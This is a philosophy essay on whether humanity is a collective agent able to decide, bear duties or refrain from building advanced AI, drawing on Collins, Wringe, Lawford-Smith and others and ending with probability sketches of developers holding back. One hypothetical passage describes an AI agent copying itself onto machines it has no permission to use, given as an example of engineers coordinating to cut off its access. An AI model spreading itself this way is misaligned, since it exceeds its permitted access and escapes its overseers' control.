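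Someone who thinks humanity is an agent might compare it to a beehive. Pettit accepts that a hive acts for goals much as a single animal does, coping with new nest sites, changing food sources and enemies, though the bees act more or less mechanically. Markets and rivalry might organise people in the same way without their noticing. Pettit thinks they don't, because people regard what they do for a group as their own action, which they can justify or take the blame for. This reply isn't quite enough, because people could be responsible for their own actions and still form a hive. A better reply is that the bees' behaviour normally keeps the hive alive when its surroundings change, while it is hard to find anything that adjusts AI development to the survival of humanity. Many people who call for a pause do so because they think nothing makes that adjustment.

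### Ord's comparison with other groups

Ord could accept all of this, since he grants that humanity is disunited and replies that every other collective agent is too. OpenAI is a good example. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within a week he was back as chief executive and most of the board had gone. For a few days it was hard to say what OpenAI wanted, or who was entitled to speak for it. If a company can go through that and still count as an agent, it may seem unfair to disqualify humanity for being disorganised.

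But the people in that dispute were fighting over the right to decide for OpenAI. Once they settled who held it, the staff went back to work under one chief executive. People who disagree about whether humanity should build AI have no position to fight over that carries the right to decide for humanity. Humanity is more like a country whose government has collapsed. Its people may still trade and help each other, but nobody would say that the country had decided on its foreign policy.

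Ord also compares humanity to an adolescent who is growing stronger, likes quick rewards and is careless about the future. But an adolescent is already one agent, who later suffers from his own carelessness and so has a reason to change. A company that profits from AI while other people bear the risk may have no such reason. Rovane's view suits Ord's comparison better, because she thinks that human beings are not born agents either, but become agents by bringing some unity to what they want and do. On this view humanity could grow into an agent, but for now it would be closer to a newborn than to an adolescent.

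Another defence of group agency would lower the standard for individuals as well as groups. Vinit Haksar, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral agents* (1998), recalls that David Hume compared a person's self to a republic. If Hume is right, a person is a succession of experiences with no deeper self behind them, so the lack of a deeper self doesn't count against a group. Praise and blame depend on whether conduct comes from a lasting character, which groups can also have.

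Haksar mentions that Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century theologian, applied an idea of this kind to humanity. Edwards thought that living people were accountable for Adam's sins because they belonged to the same collective, humanity, and shared his fallen nature. But sharing a character doesn't make many individuals into one agent. Cats share a nature without making decisions as a species. Similarly, even if AI comes from humanity's curiosity or greed, that doesn't show that humanity as a whole decided to build it.

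### Does "humanity wants AI" predict anything?

Interpretivists judge whether a group is an agent by its behaviour, whereas the tests so far have looked for a structure inside it. They hold that something is an agent if people can reliably make sense of what it does by treating it as a rational being with beliefs and desires. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen defends this view of organisations. In her earlier work, *Interpreting Organizations*, she also requires an agent to have a rational point of view, from which it deliberates and for which it can answer.

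Tollefsen (2025), in *Shaping the Institutional Mind*, gives the example of the tobacco company Brown and Williamson. Researchers who studied its leaked papers concluded that the company had known for more than thirty years that cigarettes were addictive and had denied it to protect its business. That description explains decades of research, advertising and legal manoeuvres. Someone who accepted it could also have predicted what the company would do with the next unwelcome study, without knowing who ran the laboratory.

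Some philosophers doubt that even companies have beliefs. When a car stops at a red light, the driver has seen the light, not the car. Similarly, perhaps a tobacco company's executives, rather than the company itself, know that cigarettes are addictive. Irina Spiegel criticises philosophers who attribute person-like properties, such as responsibility, to entities like Russia or Facebook. If the sceptics are right, humanity is not an agent either. But the tobacco case gives some support to Tollefsen, since the company's policy outlasted many of the people who carried it out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* says that if attributing attitudes to groups helps explain what they do, this is some evidence that groups have those attitudes, though false theories can also have explanatory power.

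To pass this test, "humanity wants AI" would have to predict something that facts about companies and states don't predict as well. It does predict that people will keep spending money on AI, but so does the fact that several rich companies want to sell it. It predicts other things badly. In 2022, the United States began restricting sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, the second-largest source of AI. This is easy to understand if the United States wants to stay ahead of China, but puzzling if both countries are parts of a single agent that wants AI.

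The reply that humanity has mixed feelings, as people do, is compatible with any outcome. If humanity wants AI, fears it, and distrusts itself, one can attribute faster development to the desire and a treaty that stops development to the fear. Daniel Dennett, the philosopher on whose work Tollefsen builds, warned against this kind of explanation with the example of a lectern. One can always say that a lectern stays where it is because it wants to and believes that it is in the best possible place, but this adds nothing to what one already knew about how the lectern would behave.

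The claim about humanity is more useful for predictions over longer periods. Someone in 1900 could have predicted that people would keep building machines to save themselves mental work, without knowing about OpenAI or which countries would be rich in 2026. For that prediction, a general claim about humanity is a better guide than facts about the companies and states of 1900, most of which have since changed greatly or disappeared.

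But her prediction works because many people in many places like to save effort, and because others can make money by helping them. It doesn't require humanity to have decided anything, any more than a prediction that people will put roofs on their houses does. The two explanations would lead us to expect different things if AI began to do more harm than good to people in general. If humanity were an agent that wanted AI for its benefits, it would then have a reason to stop, and we would expect it to try. Rivals who each expect to lose by stopping alone might carry on, and people in the industry already give this as their reason for continuing. So "humanity wants AI" does imply a distinct prediction in this case, but relying on that prediction would be unwise.

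Tollefsen doesn't extend her view to humanity. She limits it to highly structured groups that have ways of making decisions and that persist when their members change. Interpretivism is therefore closer to the other accounts than it first appears. Outsiders can interpret a company successfully because its offices, policies and procedures keep its behaviour consistent.

### Agency in degrees

The table classes humanity as not an agent, but agency probably comes in degrees. Pettit says there is a fact about what a group would do only within the range of situations it is organised to handle, and that range can be wide or narrow. The gardening club can cope with a shortage of bulbs but may have no idea what to do if the road floods. Haksar also distinguishes stronger and weaker kinds of moral agency. People tell the International Monetary Fund that it ought to do more for poorer countries, and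 they seem to be addressing the Fund itself, though he notes that it could not be punished in hell as a person could.

This is compatible with Sandberg's suggestion that humanity has shown some collective agency through agreements such as the Montreal Protocol. Unlike the people on the beach, the countries that signed it have a standing procedure. They meet regularly and can tighten its limits on chemicals as the science changes. Nearly every country takes part, which makes protecting the ozone layer the strongest case for calling humanity an agent. Even in this case, the agent is more precisely the group of countries, and their agreement gives them no way to decide anything about AI.

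Treating a group as an agent can also make it more like one. Tollefsen describes a case in which several tellers at the Bank of New England paid out cheques to one customer. Each cheque was for less than $10,000, the amount above which the bank had to report cash transactions, but together they exceeded it. No employee knew both the rule and all the payments, and the court acquitted them. But it convicted the bank, reasoning that the bank had the collective knowledge of its staff. Most banks now have software that adds up such transactions, so they keep track of the kind of information the court said the Bank of New England had.

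If enough people adopt Ord's way of speaking and criticise humanity for being reckless with AI, they may eventually set up the procedures that would make the criticism fit. But the court was dealing with a bank that already had managers, who could receive the judgment and change how the bank worked. Humanity has nobody in that position, so somebody has to create it first, as people who propose a global body for AI hope to do. Such a body would probably begin by deciding only a narrow range of questions, as the countries that protect the ozone layer do. It might be able to limit how much computing power a developer may use to train one system, but not to decide whether anyone should be building superintelligence.

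## What humanity is able to do, and whether it can have duties

Groups can do things that they have no way of deciding to do. For example, shoppers can empty a supermarket of toilet paper in a morning without anyone organising it. So even if humanity isn't an agent, it might be able to stop developing advanced AI. People who say that it ought to stop usually assume that it can. Collins argues that humanity can have abilities of this kind but can't have duties (or obligations).

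### A duet, a mob and the price of milk

An ability, in Collins's sense, is a power that works through what someone intends or chooses. Speaking English is an ability because people who know English can usually choose whether to speak it, but understanding an English billboard isn't, because they can't choose whether to understand it. Collins uses an example from the philosopher Barbara Vetter to show that an ability can belong to more than one agent, although philosophers often treat each ability as belonging to only one. If Hannah can play the piano and Jane can play the flute, the two of them can play a duet. Collins adds that this is true even if they have never met.

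She has three reasons for thinking that large, unorganised groups have abilities too:

- *Relations between the parts.* A mob can storm the US Capitol, but it isn't enough for each member to do his part whenever he likes. Jacob has to push while Joe is pushing, and neither can ensure that the other does.
- *Multiple realisability*, which means that the same ability can rest on different facts about the members. Humanity is able to make the Earth uninhabitable. If one person can no longer afford to fly but another acquires the means to cut down a forest, humanity still has that ability.
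- *Explanatory power.* Buyers and sellers can bring milk to a standard price without any of them aiming at one. Collins thinks that an ability of the whole market explains this better than a list of individual shoppers' attitudes, because what each shopper does depends on the others.

The third reason is the weakest. An economist could explain the price of milk by describing how buyers and sellers respond to each other, without mentioning a group ability. Collins replies that anyone whose explanation includes these relations has strong reason to accept the group ability too, but the economist may regard the ability as only a convenient name for the relations.

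On Collins's definition, a non-agentive group can produce an outcome if and only if every member is able to play a part in some pattern of behaviour that would robustly secure it. The members don't need to know that they are doing so. "Robustly" rules out flukes. If fifty philosophers each throw a dart at the bull's-eye, they might all hit it, but in most similar situations at least one would miss. So the group isn't able to produce fifty bull's-eyes, even if it happens to do so.

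Robustness comes in degrees and depends on how precisely one describes the outcome. In early 1989, some group was probably able to make the Berlin Wall fall, but no group was able to make it fall on 9 November of that year. The East Germans of 1989 were also more able to bring down the Wall than those of 1969 if their efforts would have succeeded in a wider range of circumstances.

Collins distinguishes being unwilling from being unable, so that people can't claim inability when they are only unwilling. For example, everyone who can touch their nose could do so at four o'clock next Tuesday. They won't, but they probably would if aliens threatened to destroy the planet otherwise. Collins counts this as an ability of humanity.

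### Could humanity keep advanced AI from existing?

Suppose the outcome is that nobody builds AI well beyond human ability in the next twenty years. Newborn babies can't intentionally play any part in this, so it is best to limit the group to what Bill Wringe, in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, calls "the global collective", all the rational agents alive at a given time. The pattern might look like this:

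| Who | Their part | If some of them refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Supply the most advanced chips only to sites that inspectors can visit | Developers can obtain chips for secret projects |
| AI companies | Train nothing beyond an agreed limit, and protect existing systems from theft | One capable company may be enough to build it |
| States | Ban such training, inspect data centres, and run no secret programme | A state can shelter a company or build the system itself |
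| Investors | Put their money into other things | Other investors may replace them, but a few large ones could keep a project going |
| Ordinary people | Mostly, stay out of the way | Usually nothing, unless they join or fund a project |

Collins counts staying out of the way as playing a part in what a group does. In her example, the journalists Anna and Berta each know a scandalous fact, and the two facts together would bring down the government. A third journalist, Carol, knows nothing scandalous. The three are still able to bring down the government, and Carol's part is not to interfere. Collins accepts that humanity is then able to bring it down too, though she grants that it may often be pointless to say so. Similarly, a dentist can play her part in preventing advanced AI by carrying on with her ordinary work.

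If everyone did their part, the outcome would be much more reliable than fifty bull's-eyes, because not training a system takes no special skill. But a company might keep to the agreed limit and still accidentally build a system far more capable than anyone had expected. So, as with the Berlin Wall, what humanity is able to ensure depends on how we describe the outcome. Humanity is more able to ensure that nobody uses more than a certain amount of computing power than to ensure that nobody builds AI beyond human ability.

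On Collins's definition, humanity probably can prevent advanced AI, at least for a while. But the definition depends on what would happen if people did their parts, not on whether they would. Someone planning a ban also needs to know what would happen if a few people refused.

At present, if one company insisted on building advanced AI, others could often stop it. The foundry in Taiwan could cut off the company's supply of chips, or the company's government could close its data centres. Stopping the American or Chinese government would be much harder. If better methods let people train the same systems with far fewer chips, stopping a single company would become harder too, and humanity would be less able to prevent advanced AI than it is now, even if everyone's wishes stayed the same.

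Humanity may be as able to build advanced AI as to prevent it, but building it requires much less cooperation. A few companies have to succeed without anyone stopping them. Preventing it requires the cooperation of everyone who could build it, or of people who can stop those who won't cooperate.

### A crowd of bad darts players

Maike Albertzart (2025) argues in *Joint Abilities* that Collins makes abilities too easy to have. A bad darts player can hit the bull's-eye only by luck, but if thousands of bad players throw, at least one will almost certainly hit it. This outcome is robust, so Collins has to say that the crowd is able to hit the bull's-eye. Albertzart says the crowd is only very likely to hit it, because an ability is something its owner can choose to use, and the crowd has no way of choosing.

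Albertzart's alternative treats joint ability as a relation between particular agents, each of whom is able to do something together with the others. Hanno is able to dance a ballet duet with Jane only if she is able and willing to dance it with him. If she breaks her leg or refuses, he keeps his general ability to dance with partners like her, but he can't dance with her. Similarly, OpenAI would be able to pause together with Anthropic only while Anthropic was able and willing to pause.

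Albertzart limits joint ability to things people do together with something like a shared goal or plan. On this view, humanity seems to lack the joint ability to prevent AI. Some people may still have an iterated ability, which is an ability to create another ability. For example, a violin teacher can give her pupils the ability to play. Similarly, governments that can't yet control AI together may be able to set up a body that can.

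One advantage of this account is that a speaker must specify who can do what with whom, instead of talking vaguely about what "we" can do. But it also makes what people are able to do depend on what they are willing to do. If two developers both refuse to pause, each can truthfully say that it is unable to pause together with the other. Albertzart could reply that each keeps its general ability to pause with a willing rival, but this doesn't help much when the only rival is unwilling for the same reason. Under Collins's definition, neither developer has this excuse. Albertzart is right, however, that an ability in Collins's sense may give nobody any control. In that sense, humanity is able to prevent AI if people could prevent it through their actions, even if nobody can ensure that they do.

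### Can humanity make a decision?

This lack of control is why Collins thinks that humanity has no duties. Her argument has two premises:

1. A non-agentive group can't make decisions.
2. Only something that can make decisions can have a duty.

If both premises are true, humanity can't have a duty to stop building AI, however important it is that someone stops. Collins tests the first premise against three ways an unorganised group might seem to decide something.

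The first is *aggregation*. Suppose everyone on Earth reads the same article one morning and decides that humanity will stop building AI. According to Collins, humanity has not decided anything, because each person controls only her own decision, and saying that "humanity decided" explains nothing beyond what "each person decided" already explains. A majority would not be enough either, since no rule lets a majority of human beings decide for the rest. If people adopted such a rule, they would commit themselves to the kind of unity that makes a group an agent.

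In a *debate*, people's decisions depend on each other more closely. Suppose AI researchers argue on an internet forum until they all decide to refuse work on the largest systems. Some have persuaded the others, but Collins would still say each has made up her own mind. Even a researcher who writes "I'll do whatever the rest of you do" is following many individual decisions, not a decision made by the forum.

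Conditional commitment is the most difficult case. The philosopher David Velleman imagines one person saying "I'll go for a walk if you will" and another answering "Then I will". Together, the two statements settle what both people will do, though neither does so alone. The heads of two AI companies could commit to a pause in the same way.

Collins replies that not every cause of behaviour is a decision. If a driver decides to turn left only if the car ahead does, both drivers' decisions cause his turn, but they haven't decided anything together. Her argument is more convincing about the drivers than about the executives, who speak to each other to settle what both companies will do. Collins sees this difference, but she doubts that a string of messages is a single thing that could count as a decision. The executives might not care about that, as long as each could cite the messages when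 shareholders asked why the company had paused. Even if two executives can decide something together in this way, the world's eight billion people have not exchanged such promises.

Gunnar Björnsson, in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, makes the same point about small groups in reply to an earlier version of Collins's argument. In his example, a beach rescue like Pettit's, strangers form a human chain by following one another into the water. In a very thin sense of "decision", the group has made one bit by bit. The strangers could soon make one in a stricter sense too, since they'd only need one person to suggest a plan and the rest to agree. Björnsson sees no reason why a parliament that takes years to decide can have duties but strangers who could decide within a minute can't.

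He may be right about the beach, but humanity is much harder to treat in the same way. The strangers respond to the same emergency, and what each does helps the others, whereas AI developers respond to each other's progress largely by trying to move faster. Nobody could suggest a plan to the whole of humanity and see within a minute whether everyone agreed.

### Can something that can't decide have a duty?

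Collins supports her second premise by observing that people make demands of adults, companies and states, which can decide whether to comply, but not of volcanoes or infants. Someone might reply that infants have duties but are permanently excused from them. Collins answers that someone with an excuse normally still owes something. A man who misses his friend's wedding because he is ill owes her an apology or at least some regret, whereas an infant who misses it owes her nothing.

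She also thinks the function of duties is to guide what people do. Suppose God or aliens told humanity through a giant loudspeaker to halt climate change. Anyone who heard this would feel it overestimated what they personally could do.

Unlike the loudspeaker's order about the climate, "Do not build advanced AI" is an order everyone can follow, and the dentist in Lima can do so without changing her plans. But "Make sure that nobody builds advanced AI" is as useless to her as the climate order. People who speak of humanity's duty to stop usually mean the second order, since they wouldn't be satisfied if the only people who complied were those who weren't going to build AI anyway.

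Wringe accepts that a duty must be able to guide someone, but he denies that it must guide whoever has it. If young children ought to keep quiet at the theatre, the people to tell are their parents, who have to quieten the children as well as be quiet themselves. Similarly, humanity could have a duty to prevent dangerous AI, which would give individual people different duties, such as helping to set up an institution that can control it.

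The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because one could just as well say that the parents have a duty to keep the children quiet and that a noisy two-year-old has broken no duty. Wringe gives duties to humanity mainly because nobody would otherwise be responsible for respecting some rights. For example, if everyone has a right to enough food, and no particular agent has a duty to provide it, humanity can be the "obligation-bearer of last resort". This reason is weaker for AI, because the people who would build a dangerous system are obvious candidates for a duty not to build it.

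### The sinking boat

In *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, Wringe argues against another objection to the idea that humanity has duties, this one from Lawford-Smith. Lawford-Smith argues that someone ought to do something only if she is able to, meaning that she could try and would be reasonably likely to succeed. An unorganised group can't try to do anything, so on this view it has no duties.

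Wringe thinks that this overlooks what people can do in the plural. He imagines a boat taking on water close to land. Some passengers can swim and others can't. The crew can get the non-swimmers ashore if the swimmers jump out, but the passengers have no time to organise themselves. If the swimmers stay in their seats and the others drown, the swimmers can hardly say that they couldn't have saved the others because they weren't a collective agent.

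The swimmers have no excuse, but this may be because each failed in her individual duty. Each could see that the boat was too heavy, that the shore was close, and that the others could see this too. Wringe calls a duty of the whole group an attractive explanation but doesn't claim it is the only one. The swimmers' task is also unusually simple, because they all have to do the same thing. With AI, a chip maker, a trade minister and a researcher would have to do different things, and each might reasonably wonder what the others expected.

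Wringe and Lawford-Smith also disagree about the German army in 1940. Lawford-Smith says the soldiers couldn't have launched a coup against Hitler, because they had good reason not to trust each other. Wringe replies that they would have stopped him if each had tried in the right way, and that we might expect them to feel ashamed or guilty that they didn't. In *What Can We Do?*, Wringe (2025) argues that people can appropriately feel a kind of collective regret about a harm that no existing agent could have prevented, if they could have formed a group able to prevent it. He takes this as a sign that groups which aren't agents can have duties. But someone who feels such regret may be regretting her own failure to help form the group.

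### What people know about their parts

Felix Pinkert and Anne Schwenkenbecher argue that several people can hold a duty together, but their conditions make such duties harder to attribute to humanity. As Wringe describes Pinkert's basic condition, people are able to do something together only if exactly one salient pattern of action would achieve it and each person believes that she needs to do her part. They may also be able to do it indirectly, by first taking a joint step that they believe will lead to it.

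Pinkert thinks people meet the belief condition for many global duties, but it is hard to see how they meet it for AI. Several rival plans exist for stopping advanced AI, including chip controls, licences, a treaty and a pact among developers, and most people have no belief about their part in any of them. A summit that picked one plan could be the first step, but only if those who had to attend believed it would lead to the remaining steps.

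Wringe objects that Pinkert's condition lets people get rid of duties by spreading pessimism. If lobbyists persuaded everyone that no pause could ever work, people would stop believing that they needed to do anything, and any duty they had together would disappear. He also imagines rescuers who pull a sunken ship's crew from the water one by one. At first they hope, but don't believe, that their actions will save everyone. They do save the whole crew, and would do so in similar cases, so it seems wrong to say that they weren't able to.

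This is a good reason to reject the belief condition, but it doesn't follow that humanity has a duty, because Collins's worry is about who could be guided by such a duty. Even a person who hopes that AI can be stopped still has to work out what she herself should do.

Schwenkenbecher's less strict condition requires that each person can do a part, that the parts are compatible, and that the people could in principle combine them on purpose. Collins objects that a group may be able to do some things only if its members aren't trying to. For example, a standard price depends on everyone thinking about their own shopping. The objection matters less for duties, since a duty that people could fulfil only by ignoring it would be strange.

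Schwenkenbecher, in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, argues that what people can know matters more than which type of group they form. She describes riding with two friends, Alice and Jane, when Jane had a bad fall. She and Alice stopped to help without first needing to work out whether the two of them were an agent.

Schwenkenbecher is more cautious about large problems. In *Getting Our Act Together*, she holds that ordinary citizens' duties about problems like world poverty are often collective only in a very weak sense. Each citizen has an individual duty, but what the whole group needs to do determines what that duty is. Collins agrees, so the two hardly differ about humanity.

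They differ more about small groups, such as the leading AI developers. The heads of these developers know roughly what the others are doing and can call each other, which makes them more like the riders than like humanity. Collins herself accepts that jointly held duties are more plausible for two people than for eight billion. So the developers might together have a duty to agree on a limit, even if humanity has no such duty.

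Olle Blomberg and Björn Petersson, in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, would add that each of them must be able to look at the situation from the group's perspective and think about what they ought to do together. Rival executives presumably can, even if competition gives them little practice. But on this view a group can have a duty without any member having a duty to contribute, so each executive would still have to work out what her own company should do.

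### Passengers on a ferry

Björnsson offers a definition under which even very large groups could have duties. A group ought to do something if doing it is morally important and the members, by caring as much as morality can demand of them, would ensure in a normal way that it gets done. He gives the example of a small ferry that would capsize if many passengers moved sideways at the same time. The passengers are sitting quietly after a day's work and nobody needs to coordinate them, but they still seem to have a duty not to capsize the ferry.

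Most people help keep advanced AI from being built simply by not building it, much as passengers help keep a ferry upright by staying in their seats. But developers are already working on it. Once enough passengers start running from side to side, the others can't keep the ferry upright by sitting still. Similarly, preventing advanced AI now requires someone to stop the developers.

It is also unclear whether caring enough would ensure that nobody built advanced AI. It might stop a person who was risking other people's lives for money. But some people build AI because they expect it to cure diseases, or because they think careful developers should build it before careless ones do. They may care as much as anyone can demand and still build it. On Björnsson's definition, humanity would then have no duty to refrain from building AI until it became clear enough that building it was wrong. It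 would be much easier to establish a duty not to release a system that everyone knew would kill its users.

Björnsson and Collins both think that the demands fall on individuals in the end. Björnsson (2019), in *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents*, argues that the most promising accounts base a group's obligations on what morality demands of individual agents. The two disagree about whether the group also has a duty when individuals would together produce something important by meeting those demands.

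### A killing on a train

In 1970, Virginia Held published the best-known case of strangers who seem to have a duty together. Seven strangers are sitting in a subway car. The second smallest pushes the smallest to the floor and begins to beat and strangle him. The other five watch, and after about five minutes the victim is dead. None of them could have stopped the attacker alone, but two or more very probably could have, without serious injury to themselves. Held thinks they had an obligation together to restrain him, because any reasonable person would want the attack to end and it was obvious what they needed to do.

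Lawford-Smith thinks the duties of individual passengers can explain this. Each ought to have been responsive to the others, for example by catching someone's eye and getting up when someone else did. Saying that the five also had a duty as a group adds nothing, because it wouldn't specify what any of them should do.

Her example of the car that needs three people to push it seems to favour individual duties too, since the third friend has only a conditional duty to push if the others will. But if all three sit down by the road, each can say that the other two were unwilling, and none has broken that duty. The driver could reasonably feel that this description leaves out something that went wrong.

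Björnsson has a similar case. You, Kim and Jo could save a drowning swimmer, but only together, and Kim and Jo would refuse whatever you did. Björnsson thinks the three of you have a duty to save the swimmer, but you have no duty to offer your help, because the offer would be useless. Someone who rejects group duties can say instead that Kim and Jo each did wrong by not being ready to help. The same reply works for the three friends by the road. Each of them lacked the readiness to push if the others would, and it is no excuse that the others lacked it too.

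### Duties for those who can act on them

If humanity has no duty to stop building AI, the duties must belong to people, companies and states. Collins says each agent has an obligation that derives from the harm in question. Humanity's ability to stop still matters for these duties, because there would be no point in organising people to do something they couldn't achieve together.

Conditional duties are most relevant to the head of an AI company who thinks the next generation of systems is too dangerous to build. If her rivals would stop when she did, she ought to stop. If they wouldn't, she is like the third friend by the car, except that he only fails to help when he sits down, while a company that carries on adds to the danger. We wouldn't excuse a passenger who joined in the attack on the train on the grounds that the victim would have died anyway. So she may have an unconditional duty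 not to build the system herself, as well as a conditional duty to join a general stop. She could object that her company makes the outcome safer by staying in the lead, but she would need evidence of this, not just evidence that others will carry on.

*Readiness to respond* matters most in an emergency. Suppose an engineer at a cloud company notices an AI agent copying itself onto machines it has no permission to use, and hears that engineers at two other companies have seen the same thing. They all want it to stop, and they know roughly what to do: cut off its access, keep the records, and warn whoever runs the next set of machines. Like the passengers on the train, they can act without first forming an organisation.

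Lawford-Smith points out that this works only when people share an aim and know their roles. A lasting limit on AI development meets neither condition, because people disagree about whether there should be one, and the inspectors, chip makers and lawyers who would enforce it couldn't each work out their role by watching the others.

In such cases Lawford-Smith, developing an idea of Collins's, appeals to *collectivization duties*, which are individuals' duties to help turn an unorganised group into one that can act. Nobody can create such a group alone, but a person can say that she is willing to cooperate, respond to others who say the same, and try to persuade those who don't. An American official who controls the export of AI chips could tell her Chinese counterpart what kind of inspections her government would accept if China accepted them too. If he made a similar offer, they could propose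 a joint inspectorate, which could then have duties of its own.

These duties face the same objection as the duty to push the car, since there may be no point in signalling to people who won't signal back. Lawford-Smith replies that a person can signal alone, and that doing so usually takes very little sacrifice. But sometimes it takes more. An engineer who says publicly that she would support a pause may lose her job, and an official who makes the first offer may look weak at home. The duty may lapse when the sacrifice is large and a response is unlikely.

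Even if everyone gives the signal, they may not agree on what the new group should do or who should lead it. Lawford-Smith accepts this, and thinks people are more likely to succeed when they already have some structure to build on. The two officials have ministries behind them and established ways of negotiating, so they can do far more than the dentist in Lima, who might only have to tell her representative that she would support a treaty.

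## Refraining is more than not building

The dentist in Lima has never built an advanced AI system, but it would be odd to say she has refrained from building one, because she couldn't if she tried. A chief executive refrains if she has the staff and chips to build the next system but decides not to because she thinks it would be dangerous. People who say that humanity should refrain from building advanced AI presumably want something more like the chief executive's decision than the dentist's inability.

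### Windows, rivers and chocolates

G. H. von Wright (1963), in *Act and Ability*, uses the word "forbear" and starts with a simple definition: an agent forbears to do something if and only if he can do it but doesn't. He then adds stronger senses of the word:

- The agent also knows that he can do it.
- He also decides not to do it.
- He also feels tempted to do it, in which case people may say that he "abstains".

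The simple definition is too weak for "refrain". A woman in a stuffy room who doesn't realise the window opens forbears to open it under that definition, but nobody would say she was refraining. To refrain, she has to know she could open it and have a reason to leave it shut.

Even the simple definition requires ability. Von Wright imagines a man beside a river that is too wide for him to swim across. He can't be said to forbear to cross it, but if he isn't sure how far he can swim, he can forbear to try. A stronger swimmer who chose not to cross would look the same standing on the bank. Like the weaker swimmer, a start-up with a few hundred chips can refrain from trying to build frontier AI but not from building it.

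Clarke, in *Negative Agency*, discusses a person who refrains from taking a chocolate. On his account, it is enough that she:

1. is able to take one and has the opportunity
2. believes that she can
3. intends not to
4. doesn't take one because of this intention, though she could still change her mind
5. is aware that she isn't taking one.

Clarke thinks people can also refrain without meeting all of these conditions. He says he has refrained from smoking for twenty years, although he was asleep for much of that time and is no longer tempted. An AI company could similarly refrain for years by keeping to a policy that its staff rarely thought about. But a company that delays a training run because its chips are late hasn't refrained, even if its delay lasts as long as that of a company finishing its safety tests.

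Someone who doesn't trust herself near chocolates might put her hands in her pockets. Clarke counts this as refraining too, since she does it to stop herself from taking one. A company could do something similar by giving an outside inspector the power to shut down its computers. But if a government seizes the company's chips against its will, the company hasn't refrained. Von Wright would say the government has *hindered* it, by making it impossible for the company to do what it could otherwise do. A world without advanced AI could therefore contain a few developers who refrained, a few whom governments hindered, and billions of people who could never have built it.

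### Suitcases, Concorde and the last biscuit

A technology can be missing for reasons other than restraint. People had wheels and luggage for thousands of years before wheeled suitcases became common. Travellers who carried heavy trunks through railway stations weren't refraining from using wheeled suitcases, because hardly anyone had thought of them.

Commercial failure is harder to classify. British Airways and Air France stopped flying Concorde, their supersonic airliner, in 2003. They refrained from flying it, since they knew they could continue and stopped because it no longer made commercial sense. But they had no objection to supersonic travel, and might well have bought a cheap supersonic aircraft if someone had offered them one. Restraint of this kind lasts only as long as the product loses money. If investors lost interest in AI, development might slow greatly without anyone having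 decided that it should.

When people deliberately give up a technology, they hold back so that it won't exist, or won't exist yet. Several people can each hold back without having any such aim. Suppose ten colleagues leave the last biscuit on the plate. One is on a diet, another thinks it would be greedy to take it, and a third is saving her appetite for lunch. Each may have refrained from eating it, but they haven't refrained together, as they would have if they had agreed to save it for a colleague who was late.

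Schwenkenbecher (2022), in *Collective inaction, omission, and non-action*, draws a similar distinction. She calls everything an agent doesn't do a *non-action*. An *omission* is an intended non-action. An *inaction* is an unintended one that still counts as a failure to act, because the agent could have acted and had sufficient reason to, or because others could reasonably expect the agent to act. Without some such limit, Schwenkenbecher, King Charles III and the rugby player Akuila Uate would count as currently failing to perform an online dance routine together.

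She applies the same terms to unorganised groups. In her example, parents decide not to vaccinate their children because they worry about side effects. If too many do this, the community loses its herd immunity, the protection people get when few others can carry a disease. Each parent has omitted something on purpose, but the loss of herd immunity is a collective inaction because nobody intended it. It would be a collective omission only if the parents decided against vaccination with the collective result in mind.

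If humanity were a group agent, it could decide not to build advanced AI, but it isn't one. The closest it could come to refraining would be for everyone able to build advanced AI to hold back, knowing that they could build it, with the aim that nobody builds it. Most people would contribute only by not interfering. This standard is generous, since it lets a small number of organisations refrain for everyone, but it is still much harder to meet than the standard for building.

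### One builder is enough

If a single developer built superintelligence, humanity would have built it in the weak sense in which humanity reached the Moon. Refraining has no such weak sense, since we would not say that humanity had refrained if nine developers held back and a tenth went ahead.

The tenth developer would also limit what the other nine could refrain from doing. Von Wright says that if I am forbearing to open a window and someone else opens it, I can no longer forbear to open it. I can only forbear to stop the other person. Similarly, once one company has built a dangerous system, its rivals can refrain from building another, but they can no longer refrain from building the first one.

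Schwenkenbecher's account implies that ten developers could together fail to keep a dangerous system from existing even though nine of them held back, which may seem unfair to the nine. She imagines two sisters, Hannah and Mona, who have good reason to sing a duet at Christmas dinner. Hannah sings her part, but it doesn't occur to Mona to sing hers. Schwenkenbecher says that the sisters have together failed to sing the duet, although only Mona failed to sing her part. She adds that failing together doesn't mean that everyone in the group is to blame, or equally to blame.

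This lopsidedness comes from how people build AI and doesn't apply to everything people do. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of incoming American missiles, judged it a false alarm, and reported it as one. His restraint alone may have been enough to prevent a nuclear war, because the warning had to go through him. If every frontier system needed a part that only one laboratory could make, that laboratory could stop everyone from building such systems by refusing to make the part. The foundry in Taiwan comes closest to that position, but several companies already have enough chips, staff and data to build frontier systems without one another's help.

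### Ten developers, or twenty

Suppose that ten developers can build some dangerous system, and that each holds back with probability 0.95. If their decisions are independent, the probability that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. With twenty developers, it is about 0.36, so someone will probably build the system even though each developer is as cautious as before.

Ten is a realistic number of developers, since there are five big American ones and six leading Chinese ones. The 0.95 chance that each holds back is only an illustration. For a 0.9 chance that all ten hold back, each would need a chance of about 0.99. If 0.95 is each developer's chance of holding back for one year, and each year is independent of the last, the chance that all ten hold back for five years is about 0.08.

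In reality, developers' decisions aren't independent, and this can matter more than how cautious each developer is. Suppose each still holds back with probability 0.95, but they all copy the same leader. Then either all ten hold back or none does, and the chance that all hold back rises from 0.60 to 0.95. Now suppose the market has room for only one such system, so no two developers ever go ahead. Each has a 0.05 chance of being the one that does, which adds up to 0.50 across the ten, so the chance that all hold back falls to 0.50.

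*Law* links the developers by giving them the same reason to hold back. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the American and Chinese governments enforce a ban that stops everyone, and that otherwise the ten developers decide independently as before. The chance that nobody builds the system is then 0.90 plus a tenth of 0.60, or about 0.96. But if those two governments drop the ban, all ten developers are free to go ahead at once.

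*Chip supply* reduces the number of developers who can build the system. If suppliers cut off seven of the ten, only three have to hold back, and the chance that they all do is about 0.86. By von Wright's definition, the other seven are no longer refraining, because they can't build it. Chip controls therefore make it more likely that nobody builds AI partly by reducing the number of developers who can refrain.

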